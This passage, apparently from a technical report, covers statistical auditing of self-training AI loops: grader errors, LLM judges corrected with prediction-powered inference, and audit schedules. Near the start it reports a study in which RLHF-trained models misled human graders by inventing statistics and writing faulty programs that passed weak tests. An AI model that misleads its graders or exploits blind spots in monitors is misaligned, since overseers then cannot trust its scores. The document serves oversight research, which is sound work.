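*From Wen and colleagues. The last column covers questions on which the outputs before and after training were both wrong.*

Human approval of the model's answers rose, although their correctness barely improved. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't trying less hard. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their verdicts on the two-choice questions were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The trained model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs often passed the few tests that the students wrote.

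Labellers' specificity on programs, the share of incorrect programs they marked as incorrect, fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. If their sensitivity, the share of correct programs they marked as correct, stayed at 90%, a fall in the model's true accuracy from 80% to 75% would look like a rise from 77.9% to 79.5%.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that the original code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but not a correct answer. The original team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, as part of a realistic design.

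Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, full passages and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they switched back to the cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance but the original effect didn't return, so the newer model or the other changes also mattered. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

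The criticism weakens the claim that normal RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't affect the measurements of human graders. Blind, paid and experienced graders accepted many more wrong answers after the outputs changed. The disputed conditions also resemble some self-training loops, in which a learned judge scores written answers without access to the correct answers. A loop that takes a majority vote over final numbers is less prone to this problem because it doesn't reward persuasive writing.

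Graders can be swayed without any fabricated evidence. Liu and colleagues found that when people rated summaries without a reference text, their ratings closely followed a general preference that was unrelated to the article and favoured longer summaries. A round of training that makes answers longer could therefore raise their grades. They got more consistent judgements by splitting a reference summary into single facts and asking annotators whether each one appeared in the summary being judged. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier datasets.

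### Where to spend extra judgements

The table below compares ways to use the same 767 judgements when sensitivity and specificity are 90% and errors are independent.

| Method | Inputs | Power for a five-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| One label per input | 767 | 80% |
| Two labels, and a third if they disagree | 352 | 68% |
| Majority of three labels | 256 | 57% |
| One label, with an expert rechecking answers marked wrong | 590 | 87% |
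| One label, plus 150 seeded answers | 617 | 72% |
| Old and new answers graded together | 383 | 48% |

*Normal approximation. The expert makes no errors and costs the same as a grader. The last row assumes a true flip rate of 10% and also measures the baseline, which the other rows take as known.*

Labelling more inputs once is usually better than labelling fewer inputs repeatedly. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved this for comparing two binary classifiers on the same labels when the labelling budget is large enough, and nearly five billion numerical checks supported it for smaller budgets. Using the majority of three labels per input raises the expected gap between the classifiers by at most 50%, but the same budget then covers a third as many inputs, which raises the standard error by 73%.

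Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including label errors that favour the worse classifier and inputs that are expensive to collect. Their proof also doesn't cover graders who judge each model's answer separately. In the paired example with 943 inputs, having a third grader settle disagreements would reduce the total from 1,886 judgements to about 1,740 by removing many false flips.

Adjudication works best when the adjudicator is better than the first graders. In the table, an expert who rechecks only the answers marked wrong finds every correct answer among them while seeing less than a third of all answers. This saves money if an expert check costs less than about twice an ordinary judgement. The auditors must apply the same rule to both versions of the model, since rechecking only the new version's rejected answers would raise its score. Repairing a benchmark justifies more effort because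 each label has to be right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised 1,143 questions by having two expert teams propose corrections independently and other experts choose or combine them.

A Dawid-Skene model helps when graders differ in skill and several of them label the same inputs. It starts from the majority vote, estimates each grader's error rates, gives better graders more weight, and repeats until the results settle. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a grader with accuracy q gets a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), so one grader who is right 95% of the time (weight 2.94) outvotes three who are right 70% of the time (2.54 together). But if most graders share a misconception, the model produces wrong labels and gives less weight to the grader who disagrees, and extra votes can't correct the shared error either.

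The best protection against grader drift is to grade old and new answers together, in random order and without naming the version. If the graders become stricter halfway through, the change affects both versions equally. This method requires grading the old answers again, so its power in the table is low unless software can first remove the pairs of identical answers. It also does not help if the new answers are more convincing. In the study by Wen and colleagues, graders did not know which version they were grading, and they still accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained.

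Auditors can detect both problems with seeded answers, which they already know to be right or wrong. With 40 wrong seeded answers, an exact test would detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 74% about 85% of the time. Smaller changes in the graders take more seeded answers to detect. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, which is enough to look like the standard drop, takes about 250 correct ones.

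The seeded mistakes must also resemble the ones the new version makes. Errors saved from round 0 may still be easy to spot when the new version's errors are not. Auditors can avoid this problem by having experts check a random sample of the new version's answers thoroughly, without a time limit.

### Questions without an agreed answer

All these remedies assume that somebody can establish the right answer, but sometimes the question is at fault. Ansari and colleagues reviewed a physics problem that required calculating an energy but didn't specify a convention, and two usual conventions gave results that differed by a factor of four. They repaired it by adding the missing definition. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* proposes keeping medical questions that can't be answered from the patient's record and making "not available" the correct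 response.

Other disputed labels stay unresolved. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but a majority agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them. For another 598, no option had a majority. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* leaves about 95 answers unchanged because nobody could prove them wrong, although a capable system disagreed with them.

Auditors can make correctness measurable by defining the right answer as whatever most qualified people would choose. Dorner and Hardt use such a definition. However, the audit then measures agreement with experts, so a model's score goes down when it finds a correct answer that most experts reject.

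Alternatively, graders can mark an answer as undecided. Suppose they judge 300 of 400 answers correct, 60 wrong and 40 undecided. The share correct in that sample is between 75% and 85%. More labels of the same quality would not narrow that range, which is wide enough to hide the whole standard drop. Auditors can still test for a drop on the questions that have an agreed answer, if they choose those questions before seeing the model's outputs. They should report the undecided share separately in each round, because if a model learns to write answers nobody can check, its hardest cases would otherwise drop out of the audit.

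## Combining human labels with model judgements

A language model used as a judge can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to grade a few, but its average score alone can't replace an audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges remain inaccurate even after developers fine-tune them to match human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by 15 points. To guarantee that a five-point drop doesn't look like a gain, the judge would need more than 97.5% agreement on both versions of the model.

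### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses human labels to measure a model judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 answers. People label another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 79, while the judge accepts 88. The judge's acceptance rate is 9 points too high on these answers, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 9 = 75%.

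That calculation trusts the judge's measured bias completely. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that reduces the judge's influence when it is unreliable. If y is the human verdict and f the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the estimate is

(mean of y on the n labelled answers) + λ × [(mean of f on the N other answers) − (mean of f on the n labelled answers)].

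In the example, the estimate is 79 + λ × (84 − 88). A weight of 0 ignores the judge and gives 79%, a weight of 0.7 gives 76.2%, and a weight of 1 gives 75%. The estimate moves down because the judge accepted a larger share of the labelled answers than of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier than average.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Over many random samples, the judge's average on the labelled answers equals its average on the others, so the term in brackets averages zero. A poor judge does make the estimate noisier.

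The argument holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample, or if the auditors know each answer's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. If they label only answers that the judge rejected and find 40 of 100 correct, the formula with λ = 1 gives 40 + 84 = 124%. Both sets of answers must also come from the same model version and the same mix of inputs. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove the graders' errors.

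### How many labels a judge can save

If the judge scores an unlimited number of answers, only the labelled sample contributes sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

[Var(y) − 2λ·Cov(y, f) + λ²·Var(f)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives Var(y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The audit is then as precise as one with

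n/(1 − r²)

human labels and no judge. At r = 0.7, 100 labels work like 100/0.51 ≈ 196. With a finite number of judged answers, the best λ is smaller by a factor of 1 + n/N and the gain shrinks a little, to about 194 labels with 10,000 judged answers and 180 with 1,000.

The correlation depends on both of the judge's error rates and on the model's accuracy.

| Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Agreement with people | r | 100 labels work like | Labels for the standard case |
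|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.86 | 373 | 108 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.73 | 214 | 190 |
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 0.61 | 160 | 253 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.51 | 136 | 303 |
| 99% | 30% | 85% | 0.46 | 127 | 330 |

*Calculated for a model at 80% accuracy, with error-free human labels and unlimited judged answers. The last column assumes a known baseline and a judge whose error rates stay the same; without a judge it is 418.*

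The lenient judge in the last row agrees with people more often than the two above it but saves fewer labels. A judge that accepted everything would also agree with people 80% of the time but would save no labels.

A judge helps less in a paired audit of free-form answers. If the flip rate is 10% and the judge grades both versions' answers with 90% sensitivity and specificity, making independent errors on the two, about two-thirds of the flips it reports are false. Human graders with those error rates had the same problem. The judge's reported flips have a correlation of only about 0.51 with the true flips, so using it reduces the number of human judgements needed from 494 to about 360.

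### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed if its agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the accuracy of the model it evaluates. The proof assumes that the judge marks each answer right or wrong, the auditors choose the labelled answers at random, and the estimate is unbiased. Under these conditions r² cannot exceed 0.5, however many answers the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method based on the same verdicts does better than the estimate with the best λ.

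In the standard case, the maximum gain is less than two. For a model at 80% accuracy and a judge with at most 80% agreement, their formula for r² gives a maximum of 1.6, which the judge in the table's third row achieves. The maximum approaches two only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

The team checked these gains on MMLU, using one model's answers as the answer key for another, and on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 instead of experts to compare chatbot responses. The possible gain stayed below two, often well below it on MMLU, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict consistently increased the gain. With that change, the gain slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was five points less accurate.

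A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes, the number of human labels needed can fall by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle save three-quarters of the labels. A team may save more than half if it has a much stronger model to grade the small one it is training, or if its model's answers are easier to check than to produce. But a team training a frontier model may not have a better judge.

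### When the judge changes along with the model

Many self-training loops use the model itself, or a closely related one, as the judge. Such a judge shares many of the model's errors, so r may be low from the start. It can fall further as training leads the model to make more of the mistakes that the judge accepts.

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and its judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity. After several rounds, the model's accuracy has fallen to 75%, and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers instead of a tenth. The judge's raw score for the model rises from 74% to 80%. Auditors who still add six points to correct for the judge's original underestimate will report 86%. Combining the judge's scores with fresh human labels still gives an estimate that is correct on average, but the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the human labels has fallen from 0.73 to 0.43,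 so 100 human labels are now only as informative as 123 would be without the judge.

An audit planned with the old correlation would use 190 labels and have about 55% power to detect the drop, instead of 80%. If auditors also used the old correlation to calculate the standard error, their estimate would be too small. They would then raise a false alarm about 11% of the time, instead of 5%, if the model had stayed at 80% and only the judge had got worse.

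They can safely keep the old λ, however, because the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. In this example, the old weight requires only about 4% more labels than the best new one. But the bias correction and the standard error must come from labels on the current version. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models and has to be estimated again for each one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human sample to estimate the judge's error rates and then tests the model on the judge's labels, so those error rates also have to be estimated again for each model.

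Software for *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can calculate sample sizes, but the auditors must supply a plausible correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. After a round that changed the model substantially, the safest plan is to collect all 418 human labels and treat any gain from using the judge as extra precision.

Retraining the judge on the audit's own labels causes a different error. The judge fits those labels unusually well, so its bias looks smaller and more certain than it is. In simulations with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 87.1% of the time when the predictor was fitted to the same labels. Cross-fitting restored coverage to 94.0%. It trains the predictor on one part of the labels, measures its errors on the rest, and then swaps the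 parts. The intervals became about a third wider but were still half as wide as those from human labels alone. With a poor predictor that was fixed beforehand, coverage was 94.9%, although giving that predictor full weight made the intervals slightly wider than using no predictor.

The reference labels must also come from humans. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All the agents and judges also came from one model family. Using such labels to correct a judge would leave any errors that the judge shares with the labelling model.

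### Choosing the most informative answers

The factor-of-two limit assumes simple random sampling, so auditors may exceed it by being more selective about which answers to label. Stratifying the sample does not help much when the judge is weak. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments at the frontier, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely improved its efficiency by more than a factor of two.

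Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, obtained larger savings without a judge by using other models' results on the same questions. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), describes each question by the abilities it seems to require and each model by how strong those abilities are. It predicts the new model's chance of success on every question, selects one at random with a preference for uncertain and informative questions, and updates the predictions after each result. If p_j is the predicted chance of success on question j, q_i the chance of selecting question i, and z_i the actual result, each selected question gives the estimate

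(average of p_j over all N questions) + (z_i − p_i)/(N·q_i).

FAQ's final estimate is an average with the same structure as prediction-powered inference. It uses predictions in place of the judge's verdicts and weights the correction by the chance of selection. The average is unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, as long as FAQ sets both the predictions and the selection probabilities before the result is known. A small share of uniform sampling keeps every question's chance of selection above zero.

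The team used results from about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions, with the older half of the models as the history and the newer half as tests. With complete histories, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the strongest alternative, even though the team chose each alternative's best settings after seeing the test results. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 random ones. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

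These savings depend on earlier results. When Wu and colleagues had none for a science benchmark and instead transferred what FAQ had learned from MMLU-Pro, the gain was at most 1.32. They expect no improvement over uniform sampling when there is no relevant information.

A self-training team could use FAQ on a fixed bank of questions, but the interval covers accuracy on that bank, not on the wider population of inputs. A reused bank has a history, which a fresh sample lacks, but selection and leakage can make the bank unreliable. If a round of training damages the model in a way not seen in earlier models, the predictions will be poor and FAQ will save fewer labels, although the estimate will remain unbiased. The smallest labelling budget in the main experiments was about 240 questions, and the interval's coverage guarantee is only approximate. With a standard bound that holds at any sample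 size, 1,200 labels gave an interval wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%.

A judge can also choose which answers people label without contributing to the score. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares two versions of a model and lets a judge direct human labels to the disagreements that look most like losses. The selection probabilities must be fixed before anyone sees the label and stay above a minimum. A stale or biased judge then wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. In the standard case at a 10% flip rate, there are only about 25 disagreements to label, so this approach saves more labels in larger audits that look for smaller drops.

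### Early stopping with a judge

The e-processes described earlier can also use a judge's predictions. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) gives a version that stays valid whenever the auditors stop and lets them update the predictor during the audit. It also covers tests for a change over time, so auditors could use it to monitor a model across rounds. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) constructs confidence sequences from similar quantities.

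*Prediction-Powered E-Values* reports case studies in which the cost of collecting data was often 100 to 1,000 times lower. An audit of a language model is unlikely to save that much. By the formula for effective sample size, a hundredfold gain requires a correlation of about 0.995 between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which means that for a model at 80% accuracy, the judge could disagree with people on only about one answer in 600.

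### Fewer than 50 human labels

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their tuned intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. Their proof applies as the number of labels grows without limit. With few labels, the auditors have to estimate λ from the same sample that was too small to measure accuracy well.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when the tuned estimate is better than human labels alone. For normally distributed scores, r must exceed 1/√(n − 2), or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting on two halves of the sample. These thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35 with 20 labels, and 0.14 and 0.21 with 50. The formula for right-or-wrong labels is more complicated, but the thresholds are a reasonable guide. A completely uninformative judge raises the variance of the cross-fitted estimate by 2/(n − 2), which is 11% with 20 labels and 4% with 50.

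A useful judge can easily exceed these correlations, so the more serious problem is confidence intervals that are too narrow. Without cross-fitting, the usual calculation always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In Mani and colleagues' experiment on protein data, the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but with 20 labels the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting largely corrected this.

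An audit with 40 labels can be misleading even when the judge is good. Suppose the model is 80% accurate and the judge accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. The judge disagrees with people on only 2% of answers, so about 45% of these audits will contain no disagreement. With λ = 1, the measured bias and its estimated standard error are then both zero. If the judge has scored 10,000 other answers, the interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 81% to 83%, which excludes the true value. With 190 labels, only about 2% of audits contain no disagreement.

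In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) also found that the tuned method can do worse than human labels alone when labels are scarce, and proposed more robust ways to estimate the weight λ. Fixing λ before the audit is simpler and avoids the error from estimating it, but does not prevent the false certainty in the example above. Fifty labels is not a sharp boundary. In an example by Mani and colleagues with right-or-wrong labels, the tuned method was best for every plausible judge at 50 labels, but no method was at 20.

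Below that size, auditors should report the ordinary interval from the human labels next to any corrected estimate. With 40 labels, a judge with r = 0.7 would at best reduce the minimum detectable drop from about 17 points to 12, so the standard five-point drop would still be far too small to detect reliably.

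## How often to audit

A team with 50 labels a round can audit every version on 50 answers or every fifth version on 250. Weiler (1952), in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, studied the same choice for factories and derived the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. The choice also depends on the effort of setting up audits and investigating false alarms, and on the harm from leaving a damaged version in the loop.

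### The cost of a schedule

Suppose the auditors label n answers every k rounds. Each audit has a fixed set-up cost S, because somebody has to draw the inputs, brief the graders and prepare seeded answers, and each label costs c. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes per program. At that rate, 50 labels take about eight hours and 250 take about 42.

A false alarm costs A, which includes the investigation and any good version that the team discards. A real drop costs H for every round it goes unnoticed, plus R for returning to an earlier version. If α is the false alarm rate per audit, r the chance that a drop begins in a given round and D the mean detection delay, the expected cost per round is roughly

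(S + c·n + α·A)/k + r·(H·D + R).

The delay depends on the interval and on the power π of a single audit. If a drop is equally likely to begin in any round, the first audit to test a damaged version comes in its (k + 1)/2-th round on average. Every audit that misses the drop adds another k rounds, and on average there are 1/π − 1 misses. Adding these gives

D = k·(1/π − 1/2) + 1/2.

Longer intervals make the first part of the cost smaller and the second part larger. For a fixed audit size, the total is lowest at

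k = √[ (S + c·n + α·A) / (r·H·(1/π − 1/2)) ].

Suppose one label costs 1 unit, setting up an audit costs 50 and a false alarm costs 500. Also suppose a five-point drop begins once in 100 rounds on average and does 1,000 units of harm per round. An audit of 250 labels with a 5% false alarm rate has 62% power, and the best interval between audits is about 5.4 rounds. If drops were four times as frequent or four times as harmful, the best interval would be half as long.

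The interval doesn't have to be exact. Auditing every ten rounds instead of every five raises the cost in this example by less than a fifth (excluding R, which is the same for both).

### Duncan's economic design

This formula simplifies the one Duncan published in 1956 for factory control charts. In his model, the process starts out working correctly, then shifts by a known amount at a random time. An inspector measures n items every h hours and looks for a cause whenever their average falls outside the chart's limits. Duncan chose the sample size, interval and limits together to maximize average net income.

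Mortarino (2009), in *Duncan's model for X̄-control charts*, sets out the calculation. A cycle begins with the process in order and ends when somebody has found and removed the cause of a shift. Dividing the expected cost of a cycle by its expected length gives the cost per hour. In the notation used here, with rounds in place of hours, the result is

(S + c·n)/k + [H·B + R + A·α·N] / (1/r + B),

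where B is the mean time the process spends out of order and N the mean number of samples before the shift. When shifts are rare, B is small compared with 1/r and N is close to 1/(r·k), which gives the simpler formula above.

B also includes the time to test a sample and find the cause. If graders take a whole round to label 250 answers while training continues, every alarm comes a round later. Duncan assumed that production continued during the search for a cause, and he did not include repairs in the cost of the chart. The cost of returning to an earlier version of the trained model therefore comes from later forms of Duncan's model.

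Some of those later models cover a process that stops during the search for an alarm's cause. Mortarino reports that Panagos and colleagues compared continuous processes with ones that stop, in 32 settings, and found a serious penalty for using a design made for a continuous process on one that stops. The penalty for the opposite mistake was smaller. A self-training team should therefore decide whether training will pause after an alarm, and then calculate the audit interval.

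In the same 32 settings, the best interval became shorter when shifts were more frequent, larger or more costly per hour, and longer when sampling cost more. Mortarino repeated the analysis with 256 settings and found that many of these effects depended on one another. For example, a higher hourly penalty shortened the interval more when the shift was small.

Auditors of a new loop have to guess most of these inputs. According to Mortarino's review, Chiu found in 1976 that a design suffered most from errors in the assumed size of the shift and in the normal mean and spread of the process. The size matters in the example because the audit takes about 6 rounds to detect a five-point drop but about 17 to detect a 2.5-point drop. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* reported in 1997 that no analytical method of this kind had found wide use, and uncertainty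 about such inputs may be one reason.

### Fifty labels every round or 250 every fifth round

The two schedules use the same number of labels. Setting the false alarm rate at 1% for each 50-label audit and 5% for each 250-label audit also matches their false alarms, at about one per 100 rounds. The last column of the table shows a CUSUM, which carries evidence from one round to the next and has the same average run length.

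| Change in accuracy | 50 every round, each judged alone | 250 every fifth round, each judged alone | 50 every round, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop of 5 points | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Sudden drop of 20 points | 1.2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Decline of 1 point a round | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

*Approximate mean number of rounds to an alarm, starting from a known accuracy of 80%. An alarm on the first damaged version counts as one round.*

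If each audit is judged on its own, a 50-label audit has only a 9% chance of detecting a five-point drop, so it usually misses the drop many times in a row. A 250-label audit has a 62% chance, which more than makes up for the longer wait between audits. For a collapse, the 50-label audit already has an 84% chance of detection, so how soon the collapse is caught depends mainly on the time between audits.

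The figure of 11 rounds comes from the normal approximation. With exact counts, an alarm at 17 errors gives a false alarm rate of 1.4% and a mean delay of 10 rounds, while an alarm at 18 gives 0.6% and 18 rounds.

The disadvantage of frequent audits comes mostly from discarding each audit's evidence before the next. With a CUSUM, which carries evidence forward between audits, detecting a five-point drop takes 7 rounds instead of 11, and detecting a collapse still takes fewer than two rounds on average.

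Set-up costs can reverse the result. The next table uses the prices from the earlier example and assumes that a 20-point collapse does four times as much harm per round as a five-point drop.

| Schedule | Cost per round if drops are 5 points | Cost per round if drops are 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 every round, judged alone | 215 | 153 |
| 250 every fifth round, judged alone | 126 | 185 |
| 50 every round, CUSUM | 175 | 169 |

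*In label prices, leaving out the cost of returning to an earlier version.*

Without the set-up cost, the CUSUM schedule would cost 125 and 119, and the spaced schedule 116 and 175. Frequent audits are therefore much more attractive for a team with permanent graders and a routine than for one that has to recruit experts each time. *What are the best sample sizes for the Xbar and CUSUM charts?* similarly found that a chart that judges each sample alone becomes more effective when the fixed cost of sampling is too large to ignore or the expected shifts are small.

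The costs for the CUSUM are rougher than the others. Many papers on economic design have used a formula by Lorenzen and Vance that needs only a chart's average run lengths before and after a shift. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, show that this formula is wrong for charts with a memory, such as the CUSUM. In their tests on EWMA charts, the formula's cost differed from the simulated cost by up to 20%, and the error generally grew with longer memory.

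The formula uses run lengths for a chart that has just started, and in the tables here the CUSUM is at zero when accuracy falls. In a real loop, earlier results would sometimes have raised the sum already, so the alarm would come slightly sooner. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulating the whole process instead, and found 10,000 simulated cycles accurate enough.

### Loops that end after ten rounds

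Duncan's model describes a process that runs indefinitely, so a mean delay of 11 rounds means little for a loop that stops after ten. The chance of catching a drop before the loop ends is more useful. Suppose a five-point drop begins in round 6. Five audits of 50 labels, each judged alone, have a 38% chance of detecting it by round 10, compared with 62% for a single audit of 250 labels in round 10. Over the whole loop, both schedules have about a 10% chance of a false alarm if nothing changes.

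If the model instead collapses to 60% in round 6, the frequent audits usually detect the drop in that round. The spaced schedule is almost certain to detect it in round 10, but by then the loop has trained four more versions from a damaged one. In a short loop, the team can combine the two schedules by using a few labels in each round and saving most of them for the version it intends to release.

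Equal intervals also assume that the risk stays constant. Banerjee and Rahim, whose work Mortarino reviews, found that varying the interval helps a lot when a process becomes more likely to fail as it ages. A loop that keeps adding generated data to its training set might behave this way, in which case its audits should be closer together in later rounds. However, the models in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment began to decline in the first round, so a team should audit the early rounds too unless evidence from similar loops supports skipping them.

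### Audits at random times

A fixed schedule can coincide with a pattern in the training. If a loop adds fresh human data every fifth round and the audit always comes right after, the auditors see the model only at its best. People can also adapt to a schedule they know, for example by testing risky training settings just after an audit and removing them before the next.

Random timing prevents both problems but makes the average wait longer. If every round has a one-in-five chance of a 250-label audit, the mean delay is 8 rounds for a five-point drop, 5 for a collapse and a little over 8 for a decline of one point a round. The wait can be much longer, because one in nine gaps between audits lasts more than ten rounds.

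Auditing one randomly chosen round in each block of five keeps the audits mostly unpredictable and adds little delay on average. The first audit after a drop then takes an average of 3.4 rounds to arrive, compared with 3 on a fixed schedule, and never more than 9. The loop's operators should not learn the chosen round in advance, or the randomness achieves little.

### Audits that follow a warning

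Auditors can also hold labels in reserve and audit as soon as an automatic signal changes, such as the loop's own score, the share of unfinished answers or the rate of user complaints. If a collapse makes many answers hit the length limit, auditors can then test the first damaged version with a full 250 labels.

A slow decline is harder to catch with a triggered audit. If the trigger compares each round with the one before, the changes may be too small to set it off, so it has to compare each round with round 0. And if the signal stays normal while accuracy falls, as the majority vote did in one of Xu and colleagues' collapsing runs, the audit never happens. Every other schedule described here would still find the drop, because none depends on the signal.

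Automatic signals are therefore a reason to add audits but not to cancel scheduled ones. Suppose the auditors keep using 250 labels every fifth round and also audit whenever the signal moves. If the signal detects 70% of collapses at once, the mean delay for a collapse falls from 3 rounds to 1.6. If it also gives a false alarm in 2% of rounds, the resulting audits add the equivalent of about six labels per round on average, including set-up. Changes to the loop itself, such as a new data source or a different judge, are also good reasons for an extra audit, and the team knows about them in advance.

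Results from earlier audits are a safer trigger because they come from human labels. Factories use control charts with a variable interval, taking the next sample sooner when the last one looked suspicious. Mortarino's review describes these charts as more effective than charts with a fixed interval. *A VARIABLE SAMPLING FREQUENCY CUMULATIVE SUM CONTROL CHART SCHEME* reports that varying the interval also makes a CUSUM chart more effective than the standard version for small to moderate shifts. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) uses Duncan's model to link the interval to the current rate of disturbances.

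In the spaced schedule, the auditors could test again in the next round whenever measured accuracy falls below 78% but stays above the alarm threshold of about 75.8%. The mean delay in detecting a five-point drop would fall from about 6 rounds to 4.5, but an unchanged model would get about 15% more audits, and labels and false alarms would rise by the same proportion.

### Returning to an earlier version

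An alarm is more useful if the team has saved checkpoints, which are copies of each version's weights, because it can then return to the last good version and lose only the rounds since. But the last version that passed an audit may not be a good one. With 250 labels every fifth round, 38% of five-point drops go undetected by at least one audit before the alarm. With 50 labels every round, the figure is 91% if each audit is judged alone.

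The team therefore needs to estimate when the drop began. With a CUSUM, a simple estimate is the round after the sum was last at zero. In the earlier example with invented results, the sum was zero in round 1 and the alarm came in round 8, so the team would go back to version 1 rather than version 7. The estimate can be several rounds off. If the stakes justify it, auditors can test stored versions on fresh inputs, starting in the middle of the suspect range and halving the range each time. Searching seven suspect versions takes about three audits, or roughly 1,250 labels in total if each audit is the size used in the standard case.

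Restoring old weights does not remove bad data. Suppose a loop adds 10,000 generated examples in each round and keeps them all. A faulty batch damages the model in round 11, and the auditors discover the damage in round 16. By then, the faulty batch and the five batches generated by damaged versions make up 60,000 of the 160,000 stored examples. If the team restores version 10 but keeps all the stored examples, more than a third of the next training set is suspect.

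The harm from keeping data that damaged versions generated depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. A five-point drop in accuracy means only about 2,500 more wrong answers among the 50,000 those versions generated. But if those errors all follow one wrong rule, the restored model can learn it, as the experiments with flipped labels in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest. The team should record which version produced each example so that it can delete the suspect ones. A loop that discards its data after each round avoids this problem, although its current weights still reflect earlier rounds.

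Kept data also changes the cost formula, which assumes the same harm H in every undetected round. If each bad round makes the next one worse, a ten-round delay does more than twice as much harm as a five-round delay, so frequent audits become more valuable. Some harm can't be undone, such as when a user has already acted on a dangerous answer. A version therefore needs its most thorough audit before release, however often the team tests internal versions.

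### Human approval in CARE

Nearly all the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed are what they call human-on-the-loop, in which an automatic signal drives the improvement and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in commercial use. The system trains a 31-billion-parameter model to handle customer service for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, using conversations in which the model made a mistake.

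A new version has to pass three checks. First, it runs 559 simulated conversations, and an external model inspects the transcripts. The average of its pass rate and the share of cases without a confirmed fault must be at least as high as the deployed version's. Next, the new version serves some customers while GPT-5.4, the model it is meant to replace, serves others. Finally, a person approves the release. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

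The external model also inspects live conversations continuously. It can review only some of them in detail, so it selects the most suspicious cases, borderline cases, and some that look harmless or belong to rare types. Reviewing this last group can reveal faults that the first screening would miss.

Each of five training rounds produced a new version, and all six versions, counting the initial one, served customers for 7 to 14 days each. The combined offline score rose every round, from 93.29 to 96.07, but customer satisfaction did not rise with it at first. The second version scored 1.1 points higher offline than the first, yet its satisfaction rating was further behind GPT-5.4's, by 8.0 points instead of 4.6. The early periods had few ratings, so the wider gap may be due to chance.

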